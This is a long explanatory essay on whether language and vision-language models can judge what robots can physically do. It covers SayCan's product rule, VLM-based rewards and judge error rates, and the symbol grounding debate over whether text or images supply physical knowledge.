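# Whether Multimodal and Embodied Pretraining Closes the Gap Between Plausibility and Feasibility

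## What plausible and feasible mean, and how models come to judge them

Many robots now take instructions in ordinary language, and a large language model, a network trained to predict text, often chooses the steps. The steps usually sound sensible, but the robot may be unable to carry them out. In a 2022 example quoted in Google's *Towards Helpful Robots*, GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, answers the prompt "I spilled my drink, can you help?" with "You could try using a vacuum cleaner". The advice was for a mobile kitchen robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) points out that the robot cannot follow the suggestion if it cannot operate a vacuum cleaner or if the room does not have one.

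Researchers disagree about how to close this gap. Some hold that a model trained on text alone cannot learn what is physically possible. Others expect models to gain the missing knowledge from images, recordings of robots at work, learning to predict video, or a robot's own trial and error. The disagreement matters in practice because engineers increasingly use such models to judge what robots do, and then use those judgments to train the robots.

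### Two different probabilities

Plausibility is how well an action or outcome fits what usually appears in a model's training data. For a language model the fit has an exact form. The model gives a string of words w₀, w₁, …, wₙ the probability

p(W) = p(w₀) × p(w₁ | w₀) × … × p(wₙ | w₀, …, wₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of a word given the words before it. Training adjusts the network so that text people really wrote gets a high value. "Vacuum cleaner" scores well after a sentence about a mess, presumably because people who own vacuum cleaners wrote much of that text. Unless the prompt describes a robot, no factor in the product depends on one.

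Feasibility is the probability that a particular robot achieves an outcome from a particular state:

feasibility = Pr(success | s, g, e, π).

Here s is the state of the robot and its surroundings at the start, and g is the goal. The embodiment e is the robot's physical form, including its limbs, grippers and sensors, and their limits. The policy π is the rule or network by which the robot chooses its actions. Changing any of the four can change the probability without changing how plausible the sentence describing the action is.

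*RoboGene* (2026), a system that generates tasks for training robots, includes a checklist of mismatches between task and machine. One entry is a single-arm robot told to unscrew a bottle cap with nothing to steady the bottle, so the bottle turns with the cap. A two-armed robot can hold the bottle with its other gripper. A one-armed robot may also succeed if someone clamps the bottle to the table, which changes s but not e. Reach also differs between arms, so a cup that one arm can reach can be too far for another. *PhysVLM* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometry of an arm's joints and each joint's range of rotation to compute where its gripper can reach.

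The policy matters as much as the hardware. When Ahn and colleagues added drawers to their robot's repertoire and gave it 21 requests, the system chose a correct sequence of steps every time, but the robot completed only 33% of them because its manipulation skills failed when it chained them together. Better training on the same arm could raise that figure. The limit lies in the body or the scene, where practice can't help, only when the probability of success is zero under every possible policy.

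*HINT-VLM* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates this kind of feasibility for a humanoid robot that pushes obstacles out of its path. The paper defines movability as the probability that the deployed robot and controller can move a given object. A push succeeds if the robot stays stable and keeps at least a tenth of its target speed of 0.5 metres per second. The initial estimates came from the yes-or-no answers of a vision-language model (VLM), a model that is trained on images or video together with text and answers in text. For three objects that the robot could move, these estimates averaged 0.33. A correction learned from about 20,000 simulated pushes by the same robot and controller raised the average to 0.90. Three objects is a small sample, but it shows that a plausibility score can also be too low.

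Work on generated video uses "plausible" in a related sense that is easy to confuse with feasibility. *RoboJudge* (2026), a benchmark built on 800 generated videos of robots handling objects, scores physical plausibility and completion of the instruction separately. A video can get full marks for physics even if the robot does the wrong thing, as long as everything in it moves as real objects do. By the same reasoning, a realistic video of a robot arm lifting a crate is not by itself evidence that the arm can lift it.

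### Judgments before and after an attempt

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy so that later attempts earn more. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but kitchen tasks have no built-in score, so the reward must come from elsewhere. Ahn and colleagues had three people watch a video of each attempt at a skill, and gave a reward of 1 if two of them agreed that the robot had done it. Traditionally, engineers write a reward by hand for each task. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes such rewards as difficult to scale and brittle when conditions shift.

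A VLM can take the place of the human raters. Chen and colleagues give the model the video so far, together with a statement that the robot in it completes the task, and read off the probability that the model assigns to "True" as the next word. The reward at time t is the logarithm of that probability:

r(t) = log p("True" | video up to t, instruction).

On 150 successful episodes, the score averaged −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with an instruction from another task, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%. The 19% is not a success rate, since all the episodes succeeded. The score is useful because it separates the right instruction from the wrong one and tends to rise as the task nears completion.

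Success detection means judging after an attempt whether the task was done. Predicting beforehand whether it can be done is harder in one respect, because there is no outcome to observe yet. If the task is to put a cup on a shelf, a model can detect success by recognising the cup on the shelf in a recording, but to predict success it has to estimate whether this particular gripper will hold this particular cup all the way up. That depends on e and π, neither of which is necessarily visible in a picture of the kitchen.

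*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) similarly distinguishes planning failures, where the intended action is wrong before the robot moves, from execution failures, where the action does not produce the intended result. The benchmark covers only execution failures, using 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public sources. The best of 13 models reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it recognised) of 0.77. As Navasardyan and colleagues note, a high score would not show that a model can foresee a failure. Both a verdict on a finished attempt and a prediction about an imagined one can serve as a reward, and in either case the robot learns the wrong thing if the judgment is wrong.

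### SayCan's product rule

The system that Ahn and colleagues built in 2022, SayCan, combined a plausibility with a feasibility by multiplying them. The robot has a list of skills, each with a short description ℓ such as "pick up the sponge". A language model supplies p(ℓ | i), the probability that the description is a valid next step for the user's instruction i. A separately trained function supplies p(c | s, ℓ), the probability that the robot completes the skill from the present state s. The robot runs the skill with the largest product

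p(ℓ | i) × p(c | s, ℓ).

The rule assumes that a failed skill makes no progress on the instruction and that a successful one makes progress with probability p(ℓ | i). After the robot runs a skill, the system adds the skill's description to the text and scores the whole list again in the new state, repeating this until "done" scores highest.

Suppose that after the spilled drink the language model gives "fetch the vacuum cleaner" a usefulness of 0.6 and "pick up the sponge" 0.3, and that the robot succeeds in fetching the vacuum cleaner once in twenty tries and in picking up the sponge nine times in ten. Multiplying usefulness by success rate gives 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 for the vacuum cleaner and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the sponge, so the robot chooses the sponge. This choice depends on the feasibility estimates being accurate enough. If the robot's chance of fetching the vacuum cleaner were wrongly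 estimated at more than 0.45, that product would exceed 0.27 and the robot would try to fetch it instead.

Ahn and colleagues obtained the success probabilities from value functions, which estimate the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onward. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and no discount for time, that expected total equals the probability of success. They used value functions from reinforcement learning even for skills whose policy was learned by imitating demonstrations, so the estimate did not always describe the exact policy that controlled the arm.

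Human raters judged 84% of SayCan's plans correct across 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, against 67% when the system used only the language model's scores. The gap was widest for instructions that depended on the current state of the robot and the room, such as putting a can on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. The figures for these were 64% and 18%, but there were only 11 such instructions, so the difference was seven correct plans against two. The robot carried out 74% of all the instructions in the mock kitchen and 60% in a real one. Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the feasibility estimates. The method also needed a trained value function for every skill it considered, and it could not assess actions outside its list of skills.

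### Measuring a judge's errors

A false success is a failed attempt that a model judges or predicts to be successful. A false failure is a successful attempt that it judges or predicts to be a failure. Suppose a model scores eight attempts, giving 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 to the four that succeeded and 0.75, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to the four that failed. If every score above 0.6 counts as "success", the model makes one false success (the 0.75) and one false failure (the 0.4). Lowering the cutoff to 0.35 removes the false failure but adds a second false success (the 0.5).

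AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the scores without a cutoff. It is the chance that a random success gets a higher score than a random failure. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of a success and a failure. The successes at 0.9 and 0.8 each outrank all four failures, the one at 0.7 outranks three, and the one at 0.4 outranks two. The success ranks higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. On 68 real objects that their robot tried to push, Yoon and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.681 for the VLM alone and 0.770 after the correction.

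AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score in the example would leave it at 0.81. But a planner or a product rule that treats the scores as probabilities would go badly wrong. The humanoid's planner, for example, weighs walking round an obstacle against pushing it, allowing for the chance that the push fails and the robot has to turn back. If the planner is given a success probability of 0.33 instead of 0.90, the robot takes unnecessary detours.

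The rate of false success also depends on the denominator. With the lower cutoff in the example, the model labels two of the four failures as successes, which is 50% of failures but only a third of the six attempts it labels successful. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) reports the share of labelled successes that were failures for two simulated tasks, each with 500 reported successes. The share was 47.6% (238) for moving an object and 31.8% (159) for inserting one. VLMs may also tend towards false success, since Navasardyan and colleagues found a bias towards predicting success when the evidence was ambiguous, though they inspected only one model's reasoning closely enough to establish this.

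### What the models learn from

The main types of model differ in what their training data record.

| Training data | What the data record | Type of model | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | What people write about things and actions | Language model | Text, with a probability for each word |
| Images or video paired with text | How things look and what people call them | Vision-language model; with further training on spatial, planning and progress-tracking tasks for robots, an embodied-reasoning model | Answers in text |
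| Robot demonstrations | What a robot sensed and how it moved, usually in attempts that worked | Vision-language-action model (VLA) | Robot actions |
| Video, usually with the actions taken | How scenes change over time | Video world model | Predicted video, or a compressed representation of it |
| Attempts with recorded outcomes | Whether a robot succeeded or failed | Value function or reward model | A probability or score |

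The boundaries between these types of model are loose. *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, describes how a VLM with a suitable interface can itself choose where a robot should move or grasp. World-action models predict future observations and robot actions together. *RoboProbe* (2026), which tests world models for robots, explains how those models are developed from ordinary video generators. A network first learns from internet video how scenes change, and conditioning it on a robot's actions then lets it predict an outcome before the robot moves.

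*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) defines a world model's general form as the probability of future states given the history and a planned sequence of actions. A VLA that only reacts to camera input falls outside this definition because it doesn't predict future states. The paper adds that a plausible prediction does not establish that the model gets the effects of actions right, let alone that it improves decisions.

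Feasibility is defined by a robot's success rate, and calculating that rate requires data on both the robot's successes and its failures. Only the last row of the table includes both. The other kinds of data provide indirect evidence, which can still be good. For example, we can know that a keyboard won't fit in a cup without watching a robot try and fail.

### Four sources of error

When a model endorses an action that the robot cannot perform, the model may lack general physical knowledge, facts about the scene, or facts about the robot's abilities, or it may have knowledge that is not reflected in its output. GPT-3's advice to use a vacuum cleaner on the spill could illustrate any of these causes. Household vacuum cleaners are poor tools for liquids, the kitchen may not have contained one, and the robot may have been unable to use one. GPT-3 might also have proposed a sponge if the prompt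 had described the robot.

General physical knowledge covers facts that hold in every room and for every machine. The keyboard and cup examples come from *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026), which paired photographs with instructions that a robot should decline. Fifty of the instructions were physically impossible in the same way as these examples. GPT-5.4 declined one of them, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined 13. These results alone do not show that the models lacked the knowledge, because a model can also go along with a request that it would call impossible if asked directly. Researchers have long disputed whether text alone can teach such knowledge, as part of a debate about symbol grounding, the connection of words to the things they stand for.

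A model can understand physics well and still not know facts about the scene, such as whether a box is full. Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that mass, friction and contact geometry cannot be recovered from static images, since two objects may look identical and behave differently when pushed. That is surely right for a single closed box, but it is less convincing for objects in general, whose appearance often allows a fair guess. Yoon and colleagues had a VLM estimate mass and friction from the image, and a correction based on these estimates improved the ranking of real objects. Sometimes the decisive fact is visible but takes up only a tiny part of the image. When Navasardyan and colleagues cropped recordings to the region that determined the outcome, the best model's balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797 with no new training. On the full recordings, no model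 had exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts touch.

To judge feasibility, a model needs information about the robot as well as the scene. *Embodied Zero-Shot Task Planning via Hardware-Aware LLM-VLM Integration for Grounded Robotic Manipulation* (2026) states that language models and VLMs have no built-in calibrated model of a robot's joints, gripper or working area. A model can therefore detect an object without knowing whether the gripper fits it. Zhou and colleagues tested VLMs on what six different arms could reach, and general-purpose models of the time scored around 55 out of 100. When GPT-4o also received a map of the arm's reach, its score on one real arm rose from 56.7 to 66.6, which suggests that the missing information had been part of the problem. On one simulated arm, the map raised the score only from 55.7 to 55.8, so supplying a fact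 does not guarantee that a model uses it. Some models also fail to keep track of a body while it moves. In *HumanCLAW*, Siyao, Gu and colleagues (2026) had nine VLMs direct a simulated body, with errors of balance and motor control factored out, and the best succeeded in 16.8% of trials. The models could recognise the target but could not reliably tell where their own body was or whether it had hit an obstacle.

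Changing only the prompt can provide evidence that a model has knowledge missing from its answers. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, an embodied-reasoning model from Google, declined 18.2% of 1,000 instructions sampled from Yeke and colleagues' benchmark. It declined 93.6% after they told it that declining was allowed, listed the grounds for declining and added worked examples. The new prompt contained no facts about the scenes in the test, so much of what the model needed must already have been available to it. But every instruction in the benchmark should be declined, so a model that refused everything would score 100%, and some of the gain may come from the new prompt making the model more likely to refuse any instruction.

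The TOPReward experiments of Chen and colleagues avoid that problem because they include both successes and failures. Across 150 successful and 129 failed attempts, progress scores that Qwen3-VL-8B wrote out as numbers separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.728, while scores from the same model's word probabilities reached 0.939. Hidden knowledge cannot account for the whole difference, because the written scores came from shuffled frames and the probability score combined several prompts. The pattern also does not hold for every model. On the related task of tracking progress through a video, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with written numbers, with a rank correlation of 0.572 against 0.430 for its word probabilities. Chen and colleagues think this reversal may partly come from the chat format that Gemini's interface imposes.

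## Whether text alone can teach what is physically possible

Of the four sources of error, a lack of general physical knowledge looks like the easiest to fix with text. People have written at length about spills, heavy loads and broken crockery, and a language model learns from more of that writing than anyone could read in a lifetime. The argument that text is not enough predates language models and began as an argument about meaning.

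### From Harnad's dictionary to the octopus

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a computer program could have a meaning of their own, beyond what people read into them. The programs in question combine symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. Harnad compared such a program to a person who has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where each word leads only to other words that the person doesn't know. Someone who already speaks another language might eventually decipher the dictionary by drawing on that language and on their experience of the world, as cryptologists have done with ancient scripts. Someone learning Chinese as a first language would have neither, and Harnad took this to be the program's position.

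Harnad's proposed solution was to connect the most basic words to perception. One kind of internal representation copies the shapes that objects cast on the senses, which is enough to tell two horses apart. Another keeps only the features that distinguish horses from everything else, which makes it possible to recognise and name a horse. In Harnad's example, anyone who can recognise horses and stripes can then learn what a zebra is from a verbal description. The scheme needs perception only for the most basic words, and much of the rest can be learned from text.

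Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the argument to language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate. Understanding e means recovering i. A language model's training text contains only the expressions, so on this view the model cannot learn the pairing, however much text it is trained on.

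Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus that is very good at statistics taps the cable, learns which replies tend to follow which messages, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. Small talk goes well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, but "Cool idea, great job!" passes as a reply. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks. A reply that only sounds suitable won't help the islander. Bender and Koller gave the same request to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

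The islander's request is a question about feasibility, and later models handle such questions much better. Bender and Koller had expected the octopus to get questions like how to build a coconut catapult wrong, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the models of that time often gave plausible answers to them. A plausible answer doesn't show that the catapult would work, but it counts against the idea that a text-trained model can only repeat stock phrases.

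In *Experience Grounds Language*, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) base the argument on what different kinds of data contain, which makes it more relevant to robots. They describe five "world scopes", each wider than the last: curated collections of text, the text of the internet, perception, physical action and social interaction. One of their examples is whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. Internet text may show that oranges and baseballs both roll. Video can show that they differ in softness, but it is likely to mislead about the force needed to squash them, because people treat baseballs so much more roughly. An agent that handles all three can learn that an orange is like a baseball in weight and texture, but like a banana in that it has a peel and gives way under pressure.

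Bisk and colleagues also expect that a model trained on video could judge whether a car will fit through a tunnel. They doubt that it could say whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make a better frisbee, since it has never thrown either. This example is weaker than the argument behind it, because making frisbees from paper plates is a common children's craft with instructions online, so a text-trained model could know the answer from reading. The argument is stronger for actions that nobody has tried or thought worth writing about.

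### What people leave unwritten

Writers assume that their readers have seen and heard much the same things, so they leave a great deal out. Bisk and colleagues regard this as the main source of reporting bias, the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people mention them. In an example from Bender and Koller, readers already assume that a dog has four legs, so a writer is more likely to mention a dog's legs if it has three.

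Reporting bias can badly distort estimates of feasibility, because feasibility is a rate. Suppose people try to open a kind of jar 1,000 times and succeed 900 times. If they write about one success in a hundred and one failure in four, the text will describe 9 successes and 25 failures. A model that calculated the success rate directly from those reports would get 26% instead of 90%. The error may well go the other way for craft projects, because people prefer to post the ones that worked. To correct either error, a model would need to know how often people report each outcome, which the reports themselves don't show.

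People write even less about actions that are obviously impossible. Hardly anyone has described failing to put a keyboard in a cup, because few people would try it. But product listings give the dimensions of keyboards and cups, and plenty of text explains that a rigid object won't fit into a smaller one. So even when reporting bias removes the direct evidence, the remaining text can be enough to infer that an action is impossible. This works well for size, but less well for whether a wet plate will slip out of a gripper, which depends on quantities such as friction that people seldom measure or publish for their own crockery.

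Text also contains some records of actions and their outcomes. Bender and Koller discuss a parallel case in computer code, arguing that a model trained only on Java programs, without seeing what they do when run, could not learn to execute one. Colleagues objected that public code includes unit tests, which state the output a function should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller accept that unit tests could supply partial grounding if the developer has equipped the model to recognise them. Accident reports, product reviews and laboratory notes do something similar for physical actions, since they pair what someone did with what happened next.

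### Meaning and information

The case against text combines two claims that people often conflate. One is that the symbols in a text-trained model have no meaning of their own. The other is that text lacks the information needed to predict physical outcomes.

Either claim could be true without the other. A tide table predicts high water accurately, even though its figures mean something only to the people who read them. A furniture remover knows what "box" and "heavy" mean, but has to try lifting a closed box to find out whether it is too heavy. Bender and Koller themselves warn against confusing what a speaker means with the truth about the world, since speakers can be mistaken or lie.

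Only the claim about information bears directly on feasibility. An estimate of Pr(success | s, g, e, π) is accurate or inaccurate whatever the symbols behind it mean. Let T stand for all the text available to a model, from its training and its prompt. The best estimate the model can give is

Pr(success | T).

A text-only model cannot distinguish between two situations that have the same text description but different chances of success. Suppose a robot can lift an empty box 95% of the time and a full one 5% of the time, half of all boxes are full, and the prompt mentions only "a closed box". The best estimate for every box is then 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is correct on average but does not help decide which box to lift. Adding the box's weight to the prompt could improve the estimate, but a deeper understanding of the word "box" would not.

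Bender and Koller hold that no amount of text can supply meaning, because meaning requires something other than text. But more text can add information about the physical world. A second million pages may well include the weight of a cast-iron pan that the first million left out, though no number of pages written before a robot encounters a particular box will include that box's weight.

### Whether meaning requires senses or a body

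Several philosophers now reject even the claim about meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding. A word may be linked to things in the world, to sensory and motor representations, to other words, to what a conversation partner understands by it, or to a store of facts. They argue that only the link to the world, which they call referential grounding, answers Harnad's question, because the other four connect one representation to another. Harnad's own solution fails by this standard because linking the word "horse" to an internal image of a horse does not explain what makes the image about horses.

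On their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, possibly through a long chain of causes, and if evolution or training selected it for carrying that information. Text can satisfy the first condition because its authors live in the world. Most people know of enriched uranium only through other people's words, yet their thoughts are still about uranium.

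Some models fail the second condition, but fine-tuning can enable a model to meet it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers, partly by whether they are true, and the training favours internal states that lead to true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that a text-only model trained in this way can have referential grounding. CLIP, an early model that learned to match images with captions, lacks it because its training did not depend on describing the world correctly. Images and a body are therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

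Referential grounding, the connection between a model's words and things in the world, is very different from information about what is feasible. In "The Vector Grounding Problem," Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that SayCan's robot helped ground its language model, because nobody trained that model on the success or failure of the robot's actions. Yet Ahn and colleagues made the system better at choosing feasible actions by adding estimates of success, without changing the language model. Conversely, a chatbot trained on human feedback may have referential grounding but no information about the robot's gripper. In a later blog post with the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière expect more from vision-language-action models, whose training ties perception and action to success.

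David Chalmers argues in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023) that a being with no senses could in principle think. If so, the lack of senses does not by itself prove that language models cannot think. Chalmers does not claim that they do, and he argues that a thinker without senses would be significantly limited in what it could think about. His argument therefore does not show that a language model can reliably judge grip, weight and balance.

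Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, reply that models only borrow the grounding of human authors. They compare two routes from a question to a claim about the world. A person can consult written sources and can also go and look, whereas a language model has only a processed version of the written sources. For a question h, they write P_human(h) for the set of claims that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable sources, and P_AI(h) for the claims that a reader takes from the model's output. The output is sound if

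P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

and any claim outside the human set is a hallucination. A sound claim can still be false if the sources are wrong, and a hallucination can happen to be true. Suppose no existing text settles whether a certain gripper can hold a certain pan. Every definite answer from the model is then a hallucination, including the correct one. A robot's engineers would care more about whether the answer was correct, but the definition does show why borrowed knowledge gives out where human records do.

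Philosophers still dispute whether borrowed grounding counts as real grounding, and Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, considers the problem unsolved. A robot's success rate doesn't depend on the answer. The two camps are closer on information than they appear, because Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that text carries less information about the world than perception does. They imagine a model that learns to predict recordings from brain implants, which capture everything millions of people perceive and do over a lifetime. Like a language model, it would learn only from data that people had generated, but the recordings would contain far more than text does about how the world is structured and how it responds to human action. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat this as a difference of degree, which experiments can help measure.

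### What models recover from text

Text-trained models do well in domains with a clear structure. In a 2022 experiment by Patel and Pavlick, which Coelho Mollo and Millière describe, GPT-3 was given a few colour names paired with numerical colour codes and then produced good codes for other names. Other researchers found that the internal representations of language models predict the coordinates of cities better than chance. A model trained only on written moves from the board game Othello developed an internal representation of the board. In each case the text tightly constrains the answer. For example, whether an Othello move is legal depends on where the pieces are. Ordinary descriptions of cooking or cleaning constrain forces and friction much more loosely.

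Concept ratings cover more of human experience. In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, trained on text, and GPT-4, trained on text and images, to rate 4,442 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales cover properties such as how good or bad something is, how large it is, or how easy it is to imagine. The other eleven measure how strongly people experience what the word refers to through each of six senses, including the sense of the body's internal state, and through actions with five parts of the body. They measured agreement between the model and human ratings by rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the words in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

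The median correlation for GPT-3.5 was 0.64 on the first seven scales and 0.35 on the sensory and motor ones. The correlation exceeded 0.90 for how good or bad something is, but was only 0.38 for actions with the foot or leg. GPT-4's medians were 0.77 and 0.57. It improved most on scales related to vision, and the correlation on the visual scale rose from 0.27 to 0.76.

Images may explain that rise, but so may scale, since GPT-4 probably had about ten times as many parameters. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared two models closer in scale, using 3,611 words and six senses. GPT-4o, which also takes in audio and video, showed no better grounding than GPT-4. Paired tests that hold everything except the images constant can better separate the two explanations.

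*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites a 2025 version of the study by Xu and colleagues for the same pattern of strong agreement outside the sensory and motor scales and weaker agreement within them. The paper also reports two kinds of test on 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leading models tested also accept images, so the results provide little evidence about text alone, but they do show whether the gap has closed.

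In one test, models gave four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. Chlapanis and colleagues sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, emotions and internal states, social content, and verbal associations, and compared how often each category came up for each word in the models' answers and in people's. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions and internal states, and larger models were not reliably better.

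When the models instead rated 751 nouns directly on 14 dimensions, such as touch, movement and emotion, the best correlation was 0.76 against a human ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better. So the models can give much of this information when asked, but they don't use it as people do when answering freely. If planning works in the same way, a model may correctly state that a cast-iron pan is heavy but still ignore its weight in a plan unless the prompt mentions it.

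Both studies measure agreement with human associations, which is only loosely related to predicting outcomes. A model could predict exactly how strongly people associate a hammer with the hand and still be unable to predict whether a particular gripper can lift one. The human ratings also describe human bodies. For a robot that picks things up by suction, it matters which surfaces are smooth and airtight, and the scales don't measure that.

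### Impossible and unlikely events

Tests of event knowledge come closer to measuring feasibility. *Event Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2023) tested five language models, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), on 1,215 pairs of minimally different sentences. It compared the probabilities each model gave to the two sentences in a pair. The models almost always gave a possible event (a teacher buying a laptop) a higher probability than an impossible one (a laptop buying a teacher). They were less consistent in rating likely events (a nanny tutoring a boy) above unlikely ones (a boy tutoring a nanny).

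The laptop sentence breaks a rule about what kinds of things can buy, and text almost always follows that rule. A robot's tasks are usually more like the nanny and boy example, where both outcomes are possible and the model has to judge how likely each one is. A model could therefore reject impossible events very well and still estimate success rates poorly.

Even the success with impossible events depended on which sentences were tested. *Not Quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) paired impossible events whose words suit the topic with merely unlikely events whose words don't. Under some of these conditions, every model tested did worse than chance, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo. The models assigned a higher probability to a brake giving a car a parking ticket than to an explorer doing so. Brakes and cars often appear together in text, which makes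 "brake" a more probable word there even though a brake can't write a ticket. It is the same error as sending a robot for the vacuum cleaner because vacuum cleaners often come up in writing about messes.

The models may contain better information about what is possible than these probabilities show. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) found directions in models' internal activations that separate possible, impossible and nonsensical events more reliably than the earlier results had suggested. A low score on a test of sentence probabilities is therefore weak evidence that text failed to teach the distinction. A sentence's probability also depends on how common its words are and how well they go together, and a test that uses only the probability cannot separate these influences from a judgment of possibility.

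### Which errors text could remove

In principle, text could remove most errors that come from missing general physical knowledge. Textbooks state the laws, and catalogues and manuals record sizes, weights and materials. Some of this knowledge is scarce in text because of reporting bias, so a model has to infer much of what people leave unwritten. Text is less likely to teach the details that people know from handling things and rarely put into words, such as how hard to squeeze a ripe tomato.

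Rewording the prompt can also reduce errors that occur when a model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't use it, as it seems to have done in the refusal tests by Yeke and colleagues. More training text is not the obvious remedy for these errors.

Facts about the scene are different, because nobody had written about today's kitchen when the model was trained. A description in the prompt can supply them, and ordinary next-word training can teach a model to use such descriptions. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on what was happening. They gave each word two unrelated codes, one for the notes and one for speech, so that nothing in the input marked the "book" in a note and the "book" in a sentence as the same word. For each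 of 100 nouns they then measured the average of

log [ P(word | matching note) / P(word | note about something else) ].

A positive value means the matching note makes the spoken word easier to predict. The values were positive and larger than simple co-occurrence could explain, and results were similar when images replaced the notes. The models had learned to connect a scene with the words for it. But in the text version, a person had first watched the scene and written the notes. Likewise, a person or a sensor must establish that the box is full before that fact can be included in a robot's prompt.

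Text is also limited in what it can teach a model about a robot's own abilities. A manual can list an arm's reach, maximum load and gripper width, and a model can use these to rule out many actions. No manual gives the probability that the current policy will pick up a wet sponge from the edge of a sink. A log could provide an estimate in text, such as nine successes in ten attempts, but the robot would first have to make those attempts, and retraining the policy could change the result.

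## What training on images and embodied-reasoning tasks adds

A camera can give a model facts about the scene that nobody has written down. If a box stands open, an image shows whether it is full. Let I stand for the images that a model receives along with its text T. The best estimate it can give is then

Pr(success | T, I).

The best estimate from text and an image is on average at least as accurate as the best estimate from text alone, because a model can ignore an image that adds nothing. In the earlier example of a robot lifting boxes, the best estimate from text was a 0.5 probability that the robot could lift any given box. A model that can see into the box can instead estimate 0.95 if it is empty or 0.05 if it is full. If the box is closed, the best estimate is still 0.5.

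Training on photographs and video could make up for some of the reporting bias in text, because cameras record whatever is in front of them, including things too ordinary for anyone to mention. Further training on questions that robots face, such as where to grasp a mug or whether a drawer is shut, could then teach a model which visible details matter. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), the report on Google DeepMind's first models of this type, notes that large multimodal models had become capable generalists in digital tasks, but that carrying those abilities over to robots remained a significant challenge.

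### How a language model learns to use images

Engineers usually build a VLM by extending a trained language model. A separate network, the image encoder, divides a picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Another layer converts these lists into the form that the language model uses internally for words, so that the model can process patches and words as one sequence. With patches v₁, …, vₘ, the probability of each word becomes

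p(wₜ | v₁, …, vₘ, w₀, …, wₜ₋₁).

The model's answer can now depend on the actual kitchen and, if the arm is in view, on what the robot looks like.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, report that Alibaba trained its VLM Qwen2-VL in three stages. The developers first trained the image encoder on pictures paired with text, then used larger and more detailed datasets to match images to words more closely, and finally trained the model on dialogues, some with images and some without. What the model learns from a picture therefore depends heavily on the accompanying text. A caption such as "a man carries a box" leaves out the box's weight, as ordinary prose does. Yang and colleagues likewise argue that still images with captions mostly teach surface appearance.

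### Whether image training changes general knowledge

Yang and colleagues compared VLMs with the text models they were built on to find out how much image training adds. They used 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining an experience, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin, or whether a person's elbows are above or below the hips when the hands are behind the back.

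The VLM did better in all four pairs, but only by an average of 2.32 points. Vicuna-7B rose from 38.25% to 41.64%, Mistral-7B from 42.96% to 45.64%, Qwen2-7B from 49.36% to 51.00%, and Qwen2-72B from 62.32% to 63.89%. The average gain was about 2.7 points on the visual questions and 1.4 on those about sound, touch, taste and smell. Images aren't the only difference in the Qwen2-7B pair, because only the VLM was trained to follow instructions. A version of Qwen2-7B with instruction training but no images scored 47.82%, so the VLM's gain over that version was 3.2 points instead of 1.6.

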